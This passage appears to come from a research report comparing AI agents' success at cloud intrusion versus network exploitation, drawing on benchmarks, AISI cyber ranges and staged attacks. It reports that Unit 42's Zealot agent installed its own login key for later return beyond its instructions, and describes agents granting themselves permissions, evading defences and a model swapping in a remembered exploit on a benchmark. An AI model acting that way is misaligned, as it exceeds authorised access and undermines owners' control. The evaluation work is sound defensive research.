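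Both totals leave out most failed attempts. The reports describe some failures, such as the invented account numbers, but only in intrusions that got far enough for somebody to investigate. An agent that found a key, misread the account and gave up after ten refused requests would probably not appear in any published report, so the record would look the same even if there were a thousand such failures for every intrusion like the one in November 2025.

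Most of the reports also come from Sysdig, Sygnia, Palo Alto Networks and Google, which all sell security products or services. Cases involving AI get more attention, so these companies have a reason to publish them and perhaps to prefer the more exciting reading of ambiguous traces. That doesn't mean they invented the logs. OpenAI's position is different because it was describing its own failure, and the victim had already published an account that largely agreed.

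The published cases are also a small part of all intrusions. According to CyberInsider, Google's September report draws on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of attackers and its platforms' detections. The six-hour campaign was one case among these. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and says the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures. The November 2025 case arguably belongs in that majority, since it started with a company leaving its keys in public.

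Even a complete record of these intrusions wouldn't show that agents are better suited to clouds than to networks. To test that, someone would have to give the same agent the same goal against a cloud account and a network of machines of similar difficulty, then compare how often it succeeded. No recorded case does this, and several mix the two kinds of work so thoroughly that an investigator couldn't attribute the success to either. The Marimo intruder, for example, needed the software flaw to get the cloud key, then needed that key to get into the next server.

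The Hugging Face incident comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same agents used both exploits and credentials against one company. But they used them at different points and for different purposes, and often needed one to get the other, so the incident doesn't show how often either alone would have reached the same data.

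## What controlled tests show about cloud tasks and exploitation tasks

Controlled tests can provide success rates that incident reports can't, because the researchers see every attempt. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a public leaderboard, comes closest to the comparison needed to test whether cloud attacks suit agents better. In it, the same agents attempt both cloud tasks and software exploitation tasks.

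### One set of agents, four kinds of task

Each entry in the table pairs a model with a scaffold. The scaffolds Wiz uses are three commercial coding tools (Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity) and ADK React, a simple loop that lets the model run commands. None of them has specialised hacking tools, and the agents receive only the task's instructions, with no advice on how to attack. Wiz runs each pairing three times on each task. A program checks the result, for example by looking for a hidden string that the agent could only have obtained by completing the task.

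In mid-November 2026 the table had 57 pairings, led by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with ADK React. The last two columns below show the averages of Wiz's scores for the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pairings.

| Category | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Leading pairing | Top ten | Bottom ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API security | 54 | Find and exploit flaws through a live web API, without the source code | 85.8% | 83% | 74% |
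| Web security | 29 | Read a web application's source code and write a working exploit | 74.7% | 77% | 44% |
| Cloud security | 23 | Exploit misconfigurations to reach a hidden string | 82.6% | 71% | 41% |
| Code vulnerabilities | 221 | Find the cause of a flaw in source code, or exploit a published flaw | 65.8% | 58% | 17% |

These are success rates for a single attempt. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes the first edition, which took the best of three attempts, a method that gives higher figures. An agent with an independent 35% chance of success on each attempt would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in three.

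Cloud tasks came in the middle. All 57 pairings did better on cloud than on code vulnerabilities, but 56 did better on API security than on cloud, with one tie, and 39 did better on web security than on cloud. API and web tasks both require exploiting software flaws, so exploitation evidently isn't always harder for agents than cloud work.

API security was also the category in which weak agents came closest to strong ones. In those tasks the agent sends short text requests and reads the replies, much as it would with a cloud control plane, although it often has no description of the API. This format may explain the smaller gap, which would mean it helps agents outside the cloud too, but the API tasks may simply be easy.

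### Why the categories can't be ranked against each other

A category's score depends on which tasks somebody chose to put in it. One simple way to write this uses the log-odds of success, where p is the chance that an agent solves a task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = the agent's ability at that kind of work − the task's difficulty

Cloud scores would have been higher if Wiz had picked easier cloud tasks or if the agents had been better at cloud work, so the scores alone can't separate task difficulty from skill.

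Task difficulty can have a large effect on scores. In Wiz's table, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code scored 84% on API security. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 private web and API labs, and counts a lab as solved only if the agent completes all four stages of the attack. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, solving 22 labs. Both tests cover flaws in web APIs, but BB Arena's tasks are far harder.

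In Wiz's own results, cloud and code vulnerabilities changed places between August and November 2026. In August the leading pairing scored 84.2% on API security, 49.4% on code vulnerabilities, 41.9% on web security and 35% on cloud, its worst category. By November even the lowest-ranked pairing scored higher on cloud (36.2%) than on code vulnerabilities (13.6%). The two tables support opposite conclusions about whether agents are bad at cloud tasks. Better models can't easily explain a reversal at both the top and bottom of the table, so Wiz probably changed the tasks, the scoring or both.

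The cloud scores are also imprecise because there were so few cloud tasks. A score of 35% meant 7 of 20 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the small sample, runs from about 18% to 57%. The November leader's 82.6% on cloud tasks is equivalent to 19 of 23, with an interval of about 63% to 93%. This overlaps the interval for its 65.8% on the much larger code category, which is about 59% to 72%.

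All 57 pairings did better on cloud than on code, but this could still be due to the choice of tasks, because they all attempted the same 23 cloud tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, they are easy for every pairing. Testing more agents or attempting each task three times doesn't fix this.

Comparing strong and weak agents is more reliable, because both faced the same tasks and so differences in difficulty roughly cancel out. The bottom ten pairings scored 24 percentage points higher on cloud tasks than on code vulnerabilities, while the top ten scored 13 points higher. In log-odds, the top ten led the bottom ten by 1.9 on code vulnerabilities, 1.5 on web security, 1.3 on cloud and 0.5 on API security. Stronger agents therefore gain more on code vulnerabilities than on cloud tasks, as one would expect if precision is mainly a problem for weaker models.

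### Sealed containers and a short clock

Wiz ran the agents in isolated containers with no internet access and no database of known flaws. The agents couldn't look up a cloud provider's manual or download a published exploit, as a real attacker's agent could, so their scores depend on what the models learned in training. The isolation probably lowers scores on both cloud and exploitation tasks. It may lower scores on published flaws more, because a ready-made exploit can replace most of the work, while a manual only helps with it.

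The cloud tasks come from Wiz's own hacking contests and the web tasks from a public website, and contestants often publish their solutions. A model trained on those solutions may reproduce them even in an isolated test environment. The contest set-ups are also likely to be much smaller than a company's cloud account, where many irrelevant policies and resources add to the difficulty.

Agents do much worse when they have to describe a large account completely. In Goldberg and colleagues' live AWS environment, Claude Code and Codex scored 0.44 and 0.46 respectively at identifying attack paths to privileged roles, and 0.30 and 0.08 at identifying publicly accessible storage. An attacker needs only one path, so these scores understate what the agents could do in an attack, but they suggest that high scores on small contest tasks may not carry over to a large account.

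Time limits probably favour the cloud tasks. Wiz stops each attempt after 1,000 seconds (just under 17 minutes). That is enough to try a few routes through a small cloud account, but developing an exploit can take hours. Wiz's first edition had no such limit.

The Arena also no longer includes the first edition's category for finding memory-corruption flaws from scratch. In that edition, 13 of 25 pairings scored zero in the category, according to Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*. The strongest models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Wiz described both this category and cloud exploitation as still out of reach. Because the November table has no separate score for memory corruption, it can't show whether current agents do better on cloud tasks than on finding these flaws.

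The scoring does not penalise noise, and no defender intervenes. An agent that sends 500 refused requests before finding the hidden string scores the same as one that sends five. This favours whichever kind of work leaves more traces in real life.

The choice of scaffold matters about as much as the kind of task. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 59.3% in Claude Code and 42% in ADK React. That 17-point difference is larger than the top ten's average gap between cloud and code scores, so a comparison that changed both the scaffold and the task couldn't separate their effects. Wiz avoids this problem by comparing the cloud and code scores of the same model and scaffold.

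Google has acquired Wiz, and Google's models hold the top three places. Scoring is automatic, which limits favouritism in marking, but Wiz still chooses the tasks.

### A defended AWS platform

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used one realistic target instead of many small ones. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to attack a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs on AWS. The copy held no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the live platform, and nobody had planted any weaknesses in it.

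The institute assumed an intruder who already had an ordinary researcher's access, in the form of a command line on a developer's virtual machine. From there, the goal was to gain greater permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI used three methods:

| Method | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | Read the platform's code and reported problems | The most reports rated high or critical, many of them overstated |
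| Autonomous probing | Explored the running platform by itself | Found a serious, non-obvious misconfiguration |
| Working with a person | Proposed actions that a security researcher approved one by one | Found the same misconfiguration |

Code review needed more human time than any other method, even though it took almost no setup. Experienced engineers had to check the model's reports, and found that many problems were less serious than reported or couldn't be exploited. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were covered by a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. This resembles the weakness at reading policies described earlier.

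Agents that could test their ideas on the running platform did better. The misconfiguration they found was in how the platform kept users apart. Exploiting it took five steps and let an ordinary user get into other users' work and data without any action by those users. One model found the whole chain for less than £150 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

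The AISI case is good evidence for Unit 42's claim that an agent searching a complicated account may find a path that human reviewers missed. It also weakens the objection that agents can't combine permissions across several steps. But AISI didn't name the models or report how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The agents also started inside, so they skipped the hardest part of many cloud intrusions. And AISI didn't test the same models on a conventional network of similar quality, so the case shows that agents can do this work, but not that they are better at it than at network exploitation.

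Two systems monitored the autonomous agent. The first, a basic commercial alerting product, flagged none of the agent's activity. The second combined scans of the cloud environment with a small program running on the machines, and it flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on credentials. AISI doesn't say whether the alerts came early enough for someone to interrupt the five-step attack.

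### Zealot

Unit 42's staged attack used an agent system called Zealot. The researchers built a closed environment on Google Cloud and planted weaknesses in it. They gave Zealot a starting machine inside the environment and a one-sentence goal: to steal sensitive data from the company's data warehouse. They didn't tell it which steps to take.

Zealot has four agents, a supervisor and three specialists. The supervisor holds everything discovered so far, decides what to do next and instructs the specialists. One specialist maps networks, one attacks web applications and one uses cloud credentials. Each sees only its own instructions. Unit 42 chose this arrangement after agents without a supervisor repeated one another's work or pursued conflicting goals.

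The network agent found a web application on a second network connected to its own, and the web agent exploited it to obtain a cloud credential. When the cloud agent couldn't read the data directly, it copied the data to a new location and gave itself permission to read the copy, which achieved Zealot's goal.

Cloud and network work depended on each other throughout. In one test, Zealot's first credential had few permissions. The cloud agent couldn't get further with it directly, but used it to search the cloud's inventory and found a connection to another network. The supervisor then sent the network agent to scan that network, and exploiting an application there produced a second credential with much broader permissions.

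The agents sometimes did more than their instructions required. After taking over one machine, Zealot installed its own login key so it could return later. The agents also got stuck in the loops mentioned earlier, so the system wasn't fully autonomous. Unit 42 doesn't report how many runs it made or how many would have succeeded without a person watching, so it's unclear how much the system depended on human help.

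Success is less informative here than in AISI's test because the planted weaknesses guarantee that a route exists. Unit 42 says it set out to provide evidence that agents can attack a cloud end to end, and Zealot provides it. But one successful attack can't establish that cloud attacks suit agents better than network exploitation does.

### Exploitation caught up during 2026

While these cloud tests were under way, models became much better at exploiting software. In May 2026, *ExploitBench* (2026) divided an attack on V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into 16 measurable achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code. Eight publicly available models could routinely crash the program but couldn't reliably run their own code. Four months later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning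 effort.

OpenAI warns that memory may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and used that instead. This is a problem for a benchmark, but an attacker could use either flaw. OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. In these tests, Astra ran its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

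Progress on ExploitGym was slower but still considerable. In May, Mythos Preview scored 17% and GPT-5.5 scored 13% when Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per flaw. The programs had standard defences switched off, and switching them on reduced the success rates substantially. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI used a revised set of 869 flaws and limited tokens instead of time, so some of the increase may come from longer runs.

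Other comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show a difference in the same direction. Some come from OpenAI and some from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
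| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software modelled on some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench, best of four tries | Work out how compiled programs work without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Get past defences unnoticed | 51% | 52% |

The last row is the exception. If those tasks reflect real monitoring, Astra became much better at attacking but no stealthier, and the objection about logs will remain valid longer than the objection about ability.

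OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a test version of the browser in 29 hours, then needed another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours. Both attacks required the memory-level precision that proponents of the cloud argument consider an obstacle, although Astra had the source code and could use up to 64 helper agents. However, Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

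Attackers can get some of this ability without OpenAI's permission, because anyone can download GLM 5.3, a model released in August 2026. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, reports that GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits on a browser-engine benchmark at close to Mythos Preview's rate.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that AI had probably helped develop. It was the first such case Google knew of. Google had high confidence that AI was involved because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan and may have prevented any attack.

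The flaw let an intruder skip the second sign-in check on a popular system administration tool, because a developer had written in an exception that shouldn't have been there. It didn't involve memory corruption, and the intruder still needed a valid password. Google's researchers think models are becoming good at noticing this kind of contradiction between what a developer intended and what the code allows, though models still struggle with complicated company authorisation rules. So AI seems to have helped with an exploit meant to make stolen credentials more useful, which would be hard to classify in a test that treats exploits and credentials as separate categories.

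### Cloud results for the newest models

The system cards that AI companies publish to describe a model's abilities and risks contain a good deal about exploitation. None of the automated cyber benchmarks that OpenAI adopted for GPT-6 Astra tests cloud permissions. Anthropic named ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym in its summary of the results for Claude Mythos 5.1, and all four concern software flaws.

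The most prominent outside result for GPT-6.2 Astra is on a company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a range with no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon does have a cloud score from Wiz's tests. It solved 82.6% of the cloud tasks with ADK React and 87% with Antigravity.

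The imbalance can create the appearance of a trend. Exploitation scores rose steeply in 2026 partly because researchers kept building harder tests. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to capture the model's abilities. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks can hide large differences between models when scores are close to the maximum. Few comparable tests exist for clouds, so agents may have improved at cloud intrusion just as fast without anyone measuring it.

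### Which work agents do better

For cheaper and older models, cloud tasks seem easier than finding or exploiting flaws in code. The bottom ten pairings in Wiz's table solved about two-fifths of the cloud tasks and one-sixth of the code tasks. The gap narrows as agents get stronger, which task difficulty alone wouldn't explain. This pattern fits the earlier conclusion about modest models that already have a valid credential.

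The evidence doesn't establish that the best models are better at either cloud tasks or exploitation tasks. They can follow a five-step route through a defended AWS platform and break into a current browser. Wiz's top pairings do better on cloud tasks than on code tasks but worse than on live API tasks, and these results depend on which tasks were chosen.

### A matched experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need cloud and network tasks that are otherwise as similar as possible. They could invent a company, hide the same customer database in several versions of it, and separately vary where the intruder operates and how it gets in.

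| | Starts with a valid credential | Starts with a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | A leaked access key | A web application that exposes a cloud credential |
| Company network | An employee's remote-login password | An unpatched server |

Most arguments about clouds compare tasks where the agent has both a credential and a control plane to work through with tasks where it has neither, which mixes the effects of the two. The researchers tested all four combinations, so they could separate the benefit of the credential from that of the control plane.

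Each box would need many tasks, written by different people and kept private so that models couldn't have seen the answers. The agents should range from cheap models to the best available, and should have the same scaffold, the same budget and equally good tools in both environments. They should also have manuals and published exploits, as real attackers do. The time limit would have to allow for exploit development, which might take days.

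Skilled people should attempt the same tasks, because experts are bad at guessing how hard a task will be for an AI. Irregular sorted FrontierCyber's challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium ones but 39% of the hard ones. With human results, the researchers could estimate how much better suited agents are to clouds than people are. If L is the log-odds of success:

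agents' relative advantage in clouds = (L for agents in clouds − L for agents on networks) − (L for people in clouds − L for people on networks)

If the cloud tasks were easier for everyone, people would also do better on them, and the subtraction would remove that effect. The people would need to be equally experienced in both environments, or the result would partly reflect differences in their training.

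The experiment would have to be much larger than Wiz's cloud category. It would need about 160 separate tasks in each environment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 55% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 80% would take only about 36 tasks in each. Comparing agents with people would take more tasks, because the human results have their own margin of error.

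The effects of an agent's failures should also persist, so that a server it crashes stays down and an account it gets locked stays locked. Half the runs could include monitoring of similar quality in both environments, with a responder who acts a fixed time after each alert, say 20 minutes. The other half would have neither. Comparing the halves would show how much triggering alerts reduces an agent's success in each environment.

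If the cloud argument is right, agents will gain on people in cloud tasks, whether or not the tasks start with a credential. If agents gain only in tasks that start with a credential, in the cloud or on a network, the advantage comes from stolen passwords and keys, and defenders of ordinary networks should worry just as much. If cheap models show a cloud advantage that the strongest models lack, that advantage may disappear as the stronger models get cheaper.

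## Whether host-centric ranges understate AI intrusion capability

None of the tests described so far is matched in this way. Governments and AI companies still rely largely on cyber ranges to judge how well agents can break into organisations, and the best-known ranges simulate machines on a company's own network. These ranges leave out clouds, which could make their scores too low, but some of their other omissions make the scores too high.

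### What the leading ranges contain

The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step range, has roughly 20 machines across four sections of a company network, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The agent starts with access to the network and must take complete control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish.

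In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

The institute's other range at the time was Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer that runs plant machinery. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the control system and couldn't complete the attack. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 got stuck there too. Their failures therefore don't show whether they could attack the machinery. A range that placed a cloud account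 behind a difficult network would have the same problem, because an agent that never reached the account would appear to be bad at cloud attacks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges. The institute's hardest range is now Zero Energy, which has no planted way in and which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every run.

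| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones rose from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but the 95% confidence intervals are about 11–60% and 31–83%, so the rise could be chance. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer.

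*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on each machine that blocks known kinds of attack. The institute told the agents only that they had to gain administrative control of the research network.

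The agents did this through original security research. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defended services and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen agents do in its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start. They still had no login credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold. The institute had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machine setup. The models' safeguards were off too, so the results don't measure what an ordinary customer could do with them.

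### Identity attacks are already in the ranges

Zero Energy's networks use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and groups, and who may sign in to what, on a company's own Windows machines. An intruder in Active Directory steals credentials, looks for accounts with too many rights, and moves from one identity to the next. These steps also make up much of an intrusion into a cloud account. The agents' final goal in Zero Energy was itself to recover a credential, a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

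Agents also rely heavily on credentials in ranges that begin with a software flaw. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack a simulated company of 30 machines. The agent exploited the same published flaw on ten web servers. It then tried to gain greater rights through operating-system flaws, but the builders had patched them, so it gained those rights with a default password instead. It used login keys stored on the web servers to reach ten employees' machines, where the same password worked again.

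Host-centric ranges test some identity skills, since a model already gets credit on them for finding and reusing credentials.

Some ranges have also included clouds. Two of the five in OpenAI's 2025 set used Azure. In one, the agent had to exploit a badly written web server, obtain valid Azure credentials, and use them to change a network rule that blocked its way to another machine. OpenAI rated this range as easy and thought it needed little planning. In the other, Azure's network rules were mainly an obstacle. No model OpenAI tested on the set, including o3, solved any of the five ranges without hints. A simple step through a cloud control plane evidently didn't make an intrusion easy for these agents, but they failed on the conventional networks too.

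The institute's ranges still lack cloud identity. Zero Energy has no cloud identity provider, though Zorz quotes the institute as saying that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today". An agent in Zero Energy never has to work out how several layers of cloud policy combine or take on a role in a linked account. It can't steal a token that one online application holds for another. The range also has no employees who might approve a sign-in prompt by mistake, and little of the clutter that builds up in a real company over the years.

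The institute's exercise on its own AWS platform involved cloud permissions, but it produced no success rate to compare with those for The Last Ones or Zero Energy.

### When leaving out clouds makes a score too low

Leaving cloud targets out of a range makes its scores systematically too low only if three conditions hold. Clouds must make up a large share of attackers' targets. Agents must succeed against clouds more often than against company networks. And real defenders, whom most ranges also leave out, must not reduce agents' success by more than including cloud targets would raise it.

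The three can be put into one formula. Let s be the share of targets that are in the cloud, C an agent's chance of success against an undefended cloud target, H its chance against an undefended network, and d the fraction of those successes that would survive real defences. Then:

real success = d × (s × C + (1 − s) × H)

A host-only range without defenders measures only H, the agent's success rate on host targets. Suppose H is 30%, the success rate on cloud targets, C, is 60%, and 60% of real targets are in the cloud. If the real targets also have no defenders, the agent's overall success rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30%, or 48%, so the range's 30% is much too low. The other rows of the table change one or both of the remaining conditions. All the numbers are illustrative.

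| Success on cloud targets | Defences | Real success | Score of a host-only range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 48% | 30%, too low |
| 60% | Halve success | 24% | 30%, too high |
| 15% | None | 21% | 30%, too high |
| 15% | Halve success | 10.5% | 30%, far too high |

With the figures in the first two rows, the score is no longer too low once defences prevent more than 37.5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which is not a very demanding standard for a defender.

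The share of targets in the cloud is hard to establish. Security MEA reports 2026 findings from Darktrace, a security company, that nearly 70% of incidents in the Americas began with stolen or misused accounts. Darktrace links this to companies' move to the cloud. But the figure counts how attackers got in, so it would also include someone who logged in to an office network with a stolen password. Verizon's figure for credential abuse is also far lower, at 13% of breaches. The institute says that most organisations rely on cloud identity providers and managed services, which makes a large share plausible but doesn't quantify it.

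Whether agents do better in clouds is no more settled, even after Wiz's tests.

The formula also treats each target as either a cloud or a network, but most companies have both. If an intruder can try both routes to the same data, with independent chances of 30% through the network and 60% through the cloud, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.4), or 72%. Even if the chance through the cloud is only 15%, the total is about 40%, still above the 30% measured on the range. On this view, a host-only range can give too low a score even when agents are worse at attacking clouds, because it removes a way in.

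This is probably the best argument that host-centric ranges understate what agents can do, since it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that clouds suit agents. It does assume that the second route leads to the same data and that the agent has enough time and money to try both. Thesis9 notes that the absence of cloud systems and users in Zero Energy "cuts both ways", because the agents had fewer ways in but also less to navigate. An agent that uses half its budget exploring a cloud account that leads nowhere could do worse than one that had only the network to attack.

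### Ranges with defenders

The institute's early ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts. Zero Energy's machines have automatic protection, but no security team monitors them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should now include active defenders, because models may soon complete every range of passive, vulnerable machines.

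Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used AI agents as defenders. They ran the same attacks on two simulated networks with and without these defenders, for an hour at a time, and counted how many hidden strings, or flags, the attacker captured.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
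| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The value of d therefore ranged from zero to about one, depending on how much of the network was defended. Defending one web server out of ten had almost no effect, because the other nine had the same flaw.

The zeros overstate how well the defence worked. On the larger network, the defending agents blocked nearly all connections before the attacker had gained a lasting foothold, and every server became unreachable. A company that did this would shut out its customers along with the intruder, but counting flags doesn't penalise that. The defenders also won mostly by closing weaknesses early, so these results don't show how well anyone could catch an intruder already inside.

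Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran two further tests on professional training exercises, one built for the military. In these tests, the defending agent had administrators' credentials, a description of the network and a 30-minute head start. On the military exercise, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. On the other, which modelled a technology company, it took 45% fewer machines and progressed a third as fast. In the earlier example, a 45% cut would lower real success from 48% to about 26%, just below the range's 30%.

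When a smaller model defended the same company, it detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 had. The attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model had failed to replace the stolen credentials and had locked itself out of systems it was supposed to protect. Early detection did not help here without a competent response, as the 16-day CyberStrikeAI intrusion would suggest.

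Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the professional exercises. The attacker was a model from early 2026, and stronger models might get past the same defences.

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, published a test of 18 models in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, half of each model's score came from finding flaws in compiled software and half from how far it got through a defended Active Directory network. Booz Allen scored the intrusions from network traffic, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors, not from the models' own accounts. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone responding to what the sensors detected, so "defended" may mean only that the network had protections and monitoring.

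The models attacked the network both with and without an employee's stolen credential, a difference that matters for the cloud argument. Claude Mythos became an administrator on every attempt with the credential, and it was the only model to break in from outside and take over the network without one. Three other models gained full control of the network at some point, presumably when they had the credential.

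This is close to the company-network row of the matched experiment proposed earlier. A stolen credential seems to have let more models finish the attack, which involved no cloud. Part of the apparent advantage in clouds may therefore come from starting with a valid credential, and a host-centric range can measure that effect by giving the agent one.

Booz Allen also says its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%. If that held everywhere, the 48% in the example would fall to under 2.4%, and almost any undefended range would greatly exaggerate the danger. But Booz Allen published the figure alongside a product for disrupting AI attackers, and nobody else has checked it.

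Defences may also work better in the cloud than on the network, or the reverse. Suppose defenders stop three-quarters of successful cloud attacks but only half of successful network attacks. The real success rate in the example is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 15%, or 15%, half of what the range measured. If most companies never read their cloud logs, defenders would instead stop a smaller share of cloud attacks than of network attacks. Results from a range with defenders only on the network couldn't show which case is true.

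### What changes once models complete a range

Leaving cloud systems out of a range can make its score underestimate how often real attacks would succeed only if that score is below 100%. When a model completes the range every time, H is 100%, and C can't be higher. Any error in the score as an estimate of real attack success must then be an overestimate.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is close to this point, though twelve runs leave some doubt. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete all twelve about 5% of the time.

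A perfect score can understate a model's ability because it doesn't show how much harder a target the model could have managed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes that nobody had planted, and the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. The two models had the same success rate, but the older model's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the newer one's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

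Models have also saturated simpler network tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's network attack simulations, where its predecessor had already scored 94%. Only the evasion tasks still left much room to measure improvement.

Leaving out cloud targets could matter more when a model scores near the bottom of a range. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy. If it could succeed against 30% of comparable cloud targets, and 60% of real targets were in the cloud, its true success rate without defenders would be 18%, and the range would have missed all of it. The evidence that cloud tasks are easier is also better for weaker models than for the strongest ones. The lack of cloud targets is therefore a bigger concern for someone using a host-centric range to decide that a weaker model is harmless than for someone testing the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

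But a zero can have other causes. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In Booz Allen's test, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18, scoring 13 against Mythos's 80, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen added a harness, or scaffold, which is software around the model. The network stayed the same, and the improvement was far larger than any change in the cloud arithmetic.

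When models complete the existing ranges, one response is to build more. Because the institute had only two ranges in May 2026, it left them out of its estimate of how fast models were improving. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that builds ranges automatically. The agents link small test environments, each with a single vulnerability, into longer attacks and check that each attack works. They built 1,148 ranges from 287 distinct attack chains. Models were much better at the first compromise than at moving from one machine to the next.

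RangeFactory builds its ranges from existing vulnerability environments, so if those environments contain few cloud permissions, the ranges will too. Having a thousand ranges instead of two gives a far more precise estimate, but it won't correct this bias.

### What a cloud range needs

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gives some reasons why realistic ranges of any kind are scarce. Existing ranges were mostly used to train people or test older kinds of AI, and they often steer the user towards one weakness. A realistic range needs several operating systems, segmented networks, false leads and working monitoring. The people who know how to build one are mostly busy defending real companies.

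When Ghanem spoke, the institute's solution was to run virtual machines on its own physical servers, which gave it control over every part of the network. A cloud range can't work quite the same way, because nobody can install Amazon's control plane on their own server. The builder has to either rent real accounts from the provider or write an imitation of its API.

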